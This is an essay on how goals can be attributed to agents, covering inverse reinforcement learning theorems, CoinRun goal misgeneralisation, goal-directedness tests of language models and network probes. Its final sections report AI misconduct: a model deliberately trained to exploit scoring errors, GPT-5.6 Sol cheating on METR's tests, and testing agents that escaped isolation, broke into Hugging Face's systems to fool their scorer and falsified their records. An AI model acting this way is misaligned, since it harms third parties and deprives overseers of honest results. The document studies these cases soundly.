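The free numbers arise because we can't separate what the cat enjoys now from what it expects to get later. It might sit at the mousehole because the spot is warm or because a mouse may come out. Suppose its choices show that sitting at the hole is worth 1 point more to it than sitting at the window, and that a mouse comes out half the time. The warmth plus half the value of a mouse must then equal 1 point, but we can't tell how much each contributes. Now suppose we move the cat to a kitchen where a mouse comes out only one time in ten, and its preference for the hole falls to 0.6 points. The warmth plus a tenth of the value of a mouse must then equal 0.6 points. Both results hold only if the warmth is worth 0.5 points and a mouse is worth 1.

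Cao and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify its whole reward function, up to a constant. Adding the same number to every reward makes no difference to behaviour. The environments must differ enough in what actions lead to, or in how much the agent cares about the future. With a deadline, the way the agent's behaviour changes as time runs out can also identify its rewards, provided that the rewards don't change over time, the agent's possible actions are varied enough, and we know what the final situation is worth to it.

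Other results require less information or allow weaker conclusions. Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments and assume that the agent behaves optimally in each. Cao and colleagues report that this identifies the reward up to a constant and a change of scale, which is like knowing that one room is warmer than another without choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments are varied enough in a certain mathematical sense, a learned reward will carry over to new ones even if we haven't fully identified it.

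All these results help with Scheffler's problem of multiple goals, since an experimenter can use them to vary the conditions until only one goal fits. But Cao and colleagues' theorem requires us to know the agent's rule for choosing, the value of *β* and how much the agent discounts the future, and to assume that its rewards are the same in both environments. If we don't know the rule, we can't exclude the perverse cat, which hates warmth and mice and always tends towards what it hates. It would behave like the sensible cat in both kitchens and in any other kitchen we built.

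### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward function without assuming anything about its planner. They assumed that the observer had perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the agent would do in every situation. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

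When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann tried this next. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function, taken as a pair, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. If a pair fits the cat's policy, applying the planner to the reward gives that policy, and this takes only a short extra instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.

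Several silly pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed policy. Another gives the cat 1 point for following its policy, with a planner that takes the action with the most points. A third takes away a point for following the policy, with a planner that takes the action with the fewest points. Each takes only a few more words to describe than the policy itself, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude them. It can't exclude the perverse cat either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the length of the program.

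Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy already includes what people would pay. A reasonable pair also has to specify how much of the price reflects what they want and how much is a mistake, and do so for every decision they might make. People disagree about such judgements, and a person may change their mind about what was rational after hearing an argument.

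These claims depend on the programming language, since we could invent one in which a single symbol stands for our favourite pair, making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, which seems fair, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also considered other measures of simplicity. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't exclude the silly pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated excludes the three above, but it doesn't exclude using one silly pair in some situations and a different one in the rest.

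More observations may not help, because a complete policy already specifies behaviour in every environment. The observer needs an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as a roughly rational choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are irrational.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a practical way to get some of these assumptions from data. Researchers have watched people perform tasks whose rewards were already known, used this to estimate how people make choices, and then applied the estimate to other tasks. In one study, they judged a driver's skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit obstacles. We could likewise assume that a hungry cat wants the food in a dish, and use its behaviour to estimate how it makes choices. This works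 well if we are right about the first task, but we can't establish that the cat wants the food from its behaviour alone.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes the two ways an inference like this can go wrong. Several rewards may fit the behaviour even when our model of how the agent chooses is correct, and a wrong model may lead us to a single, incorrect reward. Observing the agent in more varied kitchens helps with the first problem but can worsen the second by making us more confident in the wrong answer.

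### What the agent believes

We may have to work out what an agent believes as well as what it wants, as with the triangle and its balloons. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how to infer an agent's model of the world when we already know its goal, which is the reverse of the usual inference. In its example, an agent chooses between two treatments and scores points for curing the patient, and a hidden factor determines which treatment works. If we intervene on various parts of this situation and the agent makes a nearly optimal choice each time, we can infer from its choices approximately how it takes the relevant causes to be connected. The closer its choices are to optimal, the more accurately we can reconstruct its model.

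We usually don't know the goal or the beliefs in advance. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards it gets, but records some of them inaccurately. An observer who sees only its choices can't distinguish it from an accurate agent in a different environment. Suppose one cat lives in a house with few mice and remembers some of its misses as catches, while another lives in a house with many mice and remembers accurately. If the first cat's memories match the second cat's successes closely enough, they will visit the mousehole equally often. We could tell them apart by counting the mice they catch.

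*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the models of the world that could explain an agent's behaviour and asks what the agent might do under each. If they all lead to the same action in a new situation, we can predict that action without knowing which model is right. We could treat goals in the same way. If the cat would chase a mouse under every plausible combination of goal and belief, we don't need to choose between them to predict that it will.

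### A limit on knowledge, or no fact to know?

The theorems show that even complete knowledge of what a system would do isn't enough to identify its goal, unless we assume something about how it chooses. As with the baby who cried while his parents slept, there may still be a fact about the goal that we don't know, or the goal could be indeterminate. Many pairs of planner and reward would produce the cat's policy, but that doesn't establish whether the cat has a goal that is separate from its way of choosing.

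Reductionists who define goals by behaviour have to say that no further fact distinguishes the sensible cat that wants mice from the perverse cat that hates them. They are the same cat described in two ways. Reductionists can still prefer the first description by saying that wanting something just *means* tending to get it. This is reasonable for the cat, but it makes the definition of a goal assume that a system's planner tends to lead to what the system wants. That assumption is a problem when a system regularly fails, as Ehring's bird does. To say that the bird wants to kill but is bad at it, we have to allow a planner that doesn't lead to what the bird wants, and then behaviour no longer fixes the goal.

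Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as roughly rational, which is the assumption we need. Reading the cat as perverse is then just a worse interpretation. If two goals predict the behaviour equally well under this assumption, an interpretationist can accept that nothing makes one of them the real goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that researchers should therefore not rely only on human-like explanations, but also study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in multi-agent simulations.

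Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity threatens interpretationists who favour the shortest description that reproduces a policy exactly, because that description may be one of the silly pairs. Dennett allowed for exceptions, so he could accept "It wants a mouse" even though it predicts some of the cat's movements wrongly. He could also reject the silly pairs as useless for quick predictions, because they contain the whole policy. Allowing exceptions doesn't exclude the perverse cat, though, since "it hates mice and does the opposite of what it wants" is nearly as short. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has the same limitation, since it doesn't distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it.

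Natural selection depends on what animals do, so a selected-effects theorist can't use history to find out whether a cat's ancestors wanted mice or hated them and perversely caught them anyway. Either way, the ancestors would have eaten just as well and left just as many kittens. The theorist has to say that the goal is to catch mice in both cases, because that is the effect selection favoured. This gives a definite answer by denying that the cat could have hated mice in any other sense.

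Those who define goals by inner states have more evidence to use, because the theorems only concern behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat, and she decides to call. She may want to win the money, or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by losing, which she expects to do because he has been playing so confidently. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If we could read the program she is following, we could tell which goal she has. A program that works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half would show that she wants the money, whereas one that works out the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half would show that she wants to flatter him.

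Armstrong and Mindermann add that we also have to be sure the parts of the program do what their names suggest. If a quantity labelled "chance of winning" actually measured Alice's chance of losing, we would get her goal backwards. The thermostat's dial raised the same difficulty. Inner states may well be enough to tell the two Alices apart, but only if we have a theory of what they represent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks inside systems for a related reason. It says that behavioural experiments can in principle identify the goal of a perfectly rational agent whose environment the experimenter controls, but that these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

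Non-reductionists can say that the cat has one goal even if no experiment on its behaviour would reveal it, so the theorems limit only what we can know. But then the difference between wanting mice and perversely hating them would not affect what the cat did in any situation. It is hard to see why we should believe in such a difference in a cat, and harder still in a thermostat. The best reason to believe in it comes from our own case. A woman looking for her passport doesn't need to watch herself search the drawer to find out what she wants. If she tells us, her answer is only more behaviour, which we could explain by a perverse enough planner, but she doesn't need that answer to know what she is looking for.

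## Attributing goals to artificial agents that fail

People who test an artificial agent usually know what objective they gave it, but not whether it was pursuing that objective when it failed. Suppose a program has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, and it picks the wrong two. There are at least four explanations:

1. The program was trying to build the tallest tower but couldn't measure the blocks accurately enough.
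2. It could have measured them accurately but didn't make the effort.
3. It was pursuing a different goal, such as finishing quickly.
4. It had no stable goal, and training had only given it a habit of stacking blocks.

A program that builds a bad tower may have been trying to build a tall one but lacked the ability, or it may have been trying to finish quickly. If we give it a better ruler, the first explanation predicts a taller tower, and the second predicts that the program will just finish sooner. One bad tower isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and even a complete record of the program's behaviour wouldn't be enough without some assumption about how it makes choices. Experimenters can still vary the training and the task so that the explanations predict different behaviour.

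### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well trained agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

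In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that can get past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of a level can probably touch one that it runs past, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The designers hadn't rewarded the wrong thing either, since the agent scored badly by the same measure that had trained it. If the reward had been wrong, the agent could have misbehaved and still scored well.

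If the agent's goal wasn't to get the coin, it isn't obvious what the goal was. During training the coin was always next to a wall, so the goal could have been to reach the wall or to get as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. This favours "move right" over "reach the wall", but the character always started on the left, so an agent whose goal was to get away from its starting point would have done the same. An experimenter could test for that goal by starting the character at the right-hand end.

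The permeable wall also revealed a mismatch between the agent's actor, which chooses the moves, and its critic, which helps to train the actor by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But the actor ran through the wall, leaving the positions that the critic rated most highly. The agent as a whole therefore has two candidate goals, neither of which is to reach the coin.

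In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where it had to cross the line to get there. The reward had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, because the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a diagonal line.

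A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about leaving descendants.

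More varied training makes these failures less common. In CoinRun, the agent was much more likely to go for a moved coin if 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another kind of agent learned to seek the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels without any information about reward there.

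The coin may have had some influence even on agents that had only seen it at the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues found that such agents missed a moved coin less often than they would have if they could not see it. *CoinRun* reports a small advantage of 3.63% for its own standard agent, but suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

### A wrong goal or no goal

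Running right could be a reflex rather than the pursuit of a goal. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues adapted a comparison between agents and devices from Orseau and colleagues, which tests whether a goal or a fixed rule better explains a system's movements. They formally define a policy as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment but a goal still explains its movements better than a rule does. They tried the comparison in a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal.

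| Test | What the policy does | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Reaches the goal square | 0.9999 |
| The goal square moves | Goes to where the goal used to be | 0.9999 |
| The starting square moves | Gets stuck | 0.07 |
| Either square may move | Reaches the goal square | 0.9999 |

The policies in the second and third rows both fail, but the test distinguishes them. The policy that gets stuck had memorised a route and had no alternative when it started somewhere else. The policy that goes to the old location behaves as though that location were still its goal.

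However, the test doesn't separate a policy with no goal from one that has a goal but is very bad at pursuing it. To tell them apart, we need independent evidence of what the system can do. The calculation also requires a list of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each is. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these are generally hard to provide and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

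### Ability without effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured ability separately. They define a model's goal-directedness as its propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

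Suppose towers made from two random blocks average 15 centimetres, and two models both build towers averaging 16. The first model measures well enough to average 17 if it uses that ability fully, so it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. The second measures so poorly that it can't average more than 16, so it scores 1. The first model scores lower because it could have built taller towers with the ability it has.

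Everitt and colleagues estimated the models' abilities by testing them on parts of a task separately. They first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement was typically off by about 10%, but a model could measure as often as it liked. The researchers then asked each model to build the tallest possible two-block tower, and used its errors from the first task to simulate how well it could have done. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task.

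They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on the tower task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that their shortfall could have been due to chance. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method can still be used.

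One model's written reasoning suggests that lack of effort is the right explanation. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, though every block was shorter than that. It used these readings to build its towers and did worse than it could have.

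Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence more directly by making a tower fall during construction and letting the model either rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models that scored higher for goal-directedness tended to rebuild more of the tower. In another test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did less well than its abilities would have allowed.

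These results are good evidence that inability doesn't explain every failure, but only if a small task requires less motivation than a large one. If a model also makes little effort when it estimates a single block, we will underestimate its ability and score its goal-directedness too high.

Everitt and colleagues also measure only how directed a model is at the goal in its instructions. They point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, in which case taking few measurements could be a competent way to pursue a different goal. We could investigate this by adding a command that returns the average of 50 measurements in one step. A model that was saving time would probably use it, but a model that had no goal concerning the tower's height would have no reason to.

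### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a similar problem with a model that gets distracted. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls, as we would expect if it lacked ability. Reflecting the grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. A model that had only learned to go right would probably have done worse after these changes.

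A key had more influence. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, the key lay on one of two equally short routes. The model collected it in 67.3% of trials, although we would expect about half if the key made no difference.

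We could say that the model had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, that it mistakenly expected to need a key, or that it was distracted. It still reached the goal square in 98.9% of the trials without a door, which counts against saying that it had no stable goal. To test for a mistaken belief, we could tell the model that no door exists and see whether it still makes detours.

The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. A move away from the goal on the real grid could therefore be a step towards the goal on the model's map. The model would then have the right goal but a false belief about where the goal was.

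### Looking for the goal inside the network

When researchers find something inside a network that affects its behaviour, they may have found a goal or only a cause of the behaviour. For example, covering a cat's nose might stop it from waiting at a mousehole, but we wouldn't conclude that the cat's goal was in its nose.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) compares a network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and calls the difference a "cheese vector". When the researchers subtracted this vector from the network's activity, the network ignored the cheese. This also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which suggests that the vector carried information about the cheese's location. Subtracting it may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese without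 changing its goal.

The researchers made a second vector by comparing a maze that had a path to its extreme top-right square with one that didn't. Adding this vector made the network more attracted to the top-right corner. They suggest that the network tracks how high a priority reaching the corner is, which would be much more like a goal. But the vector may again have added false information, this time that a path to the corner existed.

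Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to a plan in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was given no explicit model of how the game works. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's internal activity how it would later enter each square and which way it would push a box off that square. These predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

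Bush and colleagues tested whether these routes affected what the agent did by building levels with a short solution and a longer one. They altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented itself as starting on the long route and never using the short one. In 200 such levels, the agent took the long route between 90% and 99% of the time, depending on which layer of the network they altered, compared with about 30% for random alterations of similar size. In another 200 levels, they made the agent push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

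The agent's internal routes therefore help to cause its behaviour, but they are means and don't by themselves show what its goal is. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention on the agent's plan as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle. These successes are better evidence of a goal, because the agent reached the same outcome by another route, which is what Nagel meant by goal-directed behaviour.

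The probes can also detect plans that never succeed. Bush and colleagues found that the network made plans even when its own character was missing from the board and nothing could push the boxes. There was no behaviour to interpret, but the network's internal activity still connected boxes with targets. We should be careful about calling those targets the agent's goals, because the probes learned to predict what the agent would do. A network that represented only where boxes usually end up might give similar results.

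Researchers can check such methods by applying them to a model whose objective is already known. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring systems that developers use to train chatbots. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's internal activity or its training data, did not.

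The model also exploited scoring errors that it had read about but not practised exploiting. This suggests that it had a general objective and not just a list of habits. The audit is encouraging, but the investigators had an advantage because someone had deliberately given the model its objective, and the training data included the documents used to do so. There may be no such documents when an objective arises by accident, as the CoinRun agent's did.

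### Five accounts of the coin

Philosophers' accounts of goals disagree about what the CoinRun agent was after when it ran past the coin.

| Account | The agent's goal | Did the agent fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' intentions | The coin | Yes |
| Training history | Probably the coin | Yes |
| Inner representation | Unknown | Depends on what controls the actor |
| Powers | Probably the right-hand end | No |
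| Interpretationism | Probably the right-hand end | No |

The designers' intentions are not entirely clear. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes the goal as collecting the coin "that lies at the end of the level", which mentions both candidate goals, the coin and the end of the level. We know the coin mattered more because the designers attached the reward to it. But even perfectly clear intentions would determine only the goal that people had for the agent. The agent could still pursue something else, just as a missile that engineers intend to hit aircraft can actually pursue chimneys.

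Training is a kind of selection history. The agent became more likely to run right because running right led to a reward, and it led to a reward only because the coin was there. On a selected-effects account, running right is therefore *for* getting coins, and an agent that runs past a coin has made the same kind of mistake as a trout that snaps at an artificial fly.

This need not conflict with saying that the agent's goal was to go right. Function and goal can differ, as they do for Wright's plankton, so running right could have the function of getting coins while its goal is just to reach the right-hand end. But someone who uses selected effects to identify *goals*, and not only functions, has to say the goal was the coin.

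It is also unclear how far training resembles natural selection. Trout compete in a population, whereas a training algorithm usually adjusts one network repeatedly, which is more like how an animal learns from its successes. In CoinRun the critic adds a further difficulty, because the actor learned to do what the critic rated highly. One could argue that training selected for high ratings from the critic, and the critic rated the wall highest. An identical network produced by accident would raise the same problem as Swampman.

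Someone who identifies goals by inner representations needs to find a stored target that controls the actor. The critic's estimates aren't enough, since the actor ran away from the place the critic rated more highly. The actor may have learned only which button to press for each arrangement of obstacles, without storing a target, in which case this account implies that it had no goal.

Someone who believes in powers can say that the agent had a plastic and persistent power to reach the right-hand end, and that this power was active when it ran past the coin. Kroll's principle supports this, because an uninterrupted run would have ended on the right. But the agent had also been able to reach coins throughout its training. This returns us to the original question of whether it had two separate powers or one power that we can describe in two ways.

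An interpretationist can point out that once the coin is moved, "it wants to go right" predicts the agent's behaviour much better than "it wants the coin". The two predicted equally well during training, but we don't have to say that the agent acquired a new goal when the coin was moved, because the trained network already determined what it would do in levels like that. But "run right and avoid obstacles" may be just as simple as an explanation that mentions goals, which would make the agent a borderline case of having a goal, like the thermostat.

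Philosophers have applied similar ideas to other AI systems. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to search ahead may be said to act for reasons. The Sokoban agent is an interesting case for him, because it seems to search ahead without anyone having given it a model. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats goal-directedness as one dimension of agency alongside others, such as autonomy and long-term planning. A system can therefore be strong in one and weak in another. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) take an interpretationist approach to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

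### When cheating counts as success

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to handle cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

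| How METR treats attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if we want to know how often the model does the task as instructed, but it could underestimate how often the model is able to, because a model that cheated might have been able to succeed without cheating. Counting cheating as success makes sense if we think the model's goal is to get a passing score and want to know how good it is at that. If METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

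We can't tell from any of these figures what the model's goal was. It may have aimed for a passing score by any means, tried to do the task properly and cheated only when it got stuck, or misunderstood what the rules allowed. METR thinks that the instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so it would be useful to test the model with clearer rules. Another useful experiment would be to add a loophole to tasks that the model has already solved honestly. If it then used the loophole, we couldn't explain the cheating by lack of ability.

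Good behaviour can be ambiguous too. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record would fit both a model with the intended goal and a model that was hiding a different one. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

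### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. The agents were supposed to solve cybersecurity tasks in a specified way. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be beaten that way, which they hadn't intended. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

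METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that scored their work, so that they could trick it into passing them, rather than to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents or the group. Many had more than one motive, but learning about the scorer was the main one for roughly 60%, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%.

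We can't make sense of the agents' behavior without considering what they believed. They had already worked out answers that the scorer would apparently have accepted, but they wrongly thought it would also check how they had obtained them, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. Given that belief, we would expect agents that wanted to pass to keep searching. If we considered only how the scorer really worked, we might conclude that these agents didn't want to pass.

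Misunderstanding the rules is a less likely explanation. METR found that the agents often acknowledged attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, and others limited what they did, but such concerns rarely had much effect.

The goal of passing their own tasks doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either. Some agents risked failing so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero and concluded "Sacrifice rational." Such agents may have valued the group's success, or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents in some situations, but the investigators didn't examine whether this was the cause. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack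 would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. It may be a mistake to look for one precise goal behind what they did.

The figures for the agents' motives are rough. There was so much text that METR used other AI agents to classify it, and it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. These analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and METR couldn't rule out that they had sometimes misled it deliberately. A small part of the record was missing, and some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

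Even a perfect classification would identify only the reasons the agents wrote down. Written reasoning is useful evidence about failure because it comes before the action and can mention a goal that the agent never reaches. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B's next move was almost certain by the time it had finished reasoning. But this doesn't show that the stated reasons determined the move, since a model could settle on a move for other reasons and write a plausible justification before acting.

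Drawing conclusions from what the agents didn't write is even harder. METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. The agents may not have been trying to avoid it, or they may have been trying to without mentioning it. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, which should give them less incentive to conceal their intentions there, but they still may not write down everything that influences them.

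We could test a stated reason by changing the situation it refers to. If an agent writes that it is breaking into a system to find out how the scorer works, we could repeat the task in a closed simulation and give the agent a full description of the scorer at the start. If it no longer tried to break in, we would have good evidence that it had given its real reason, but if it still broke in, we would have to look for another reason.
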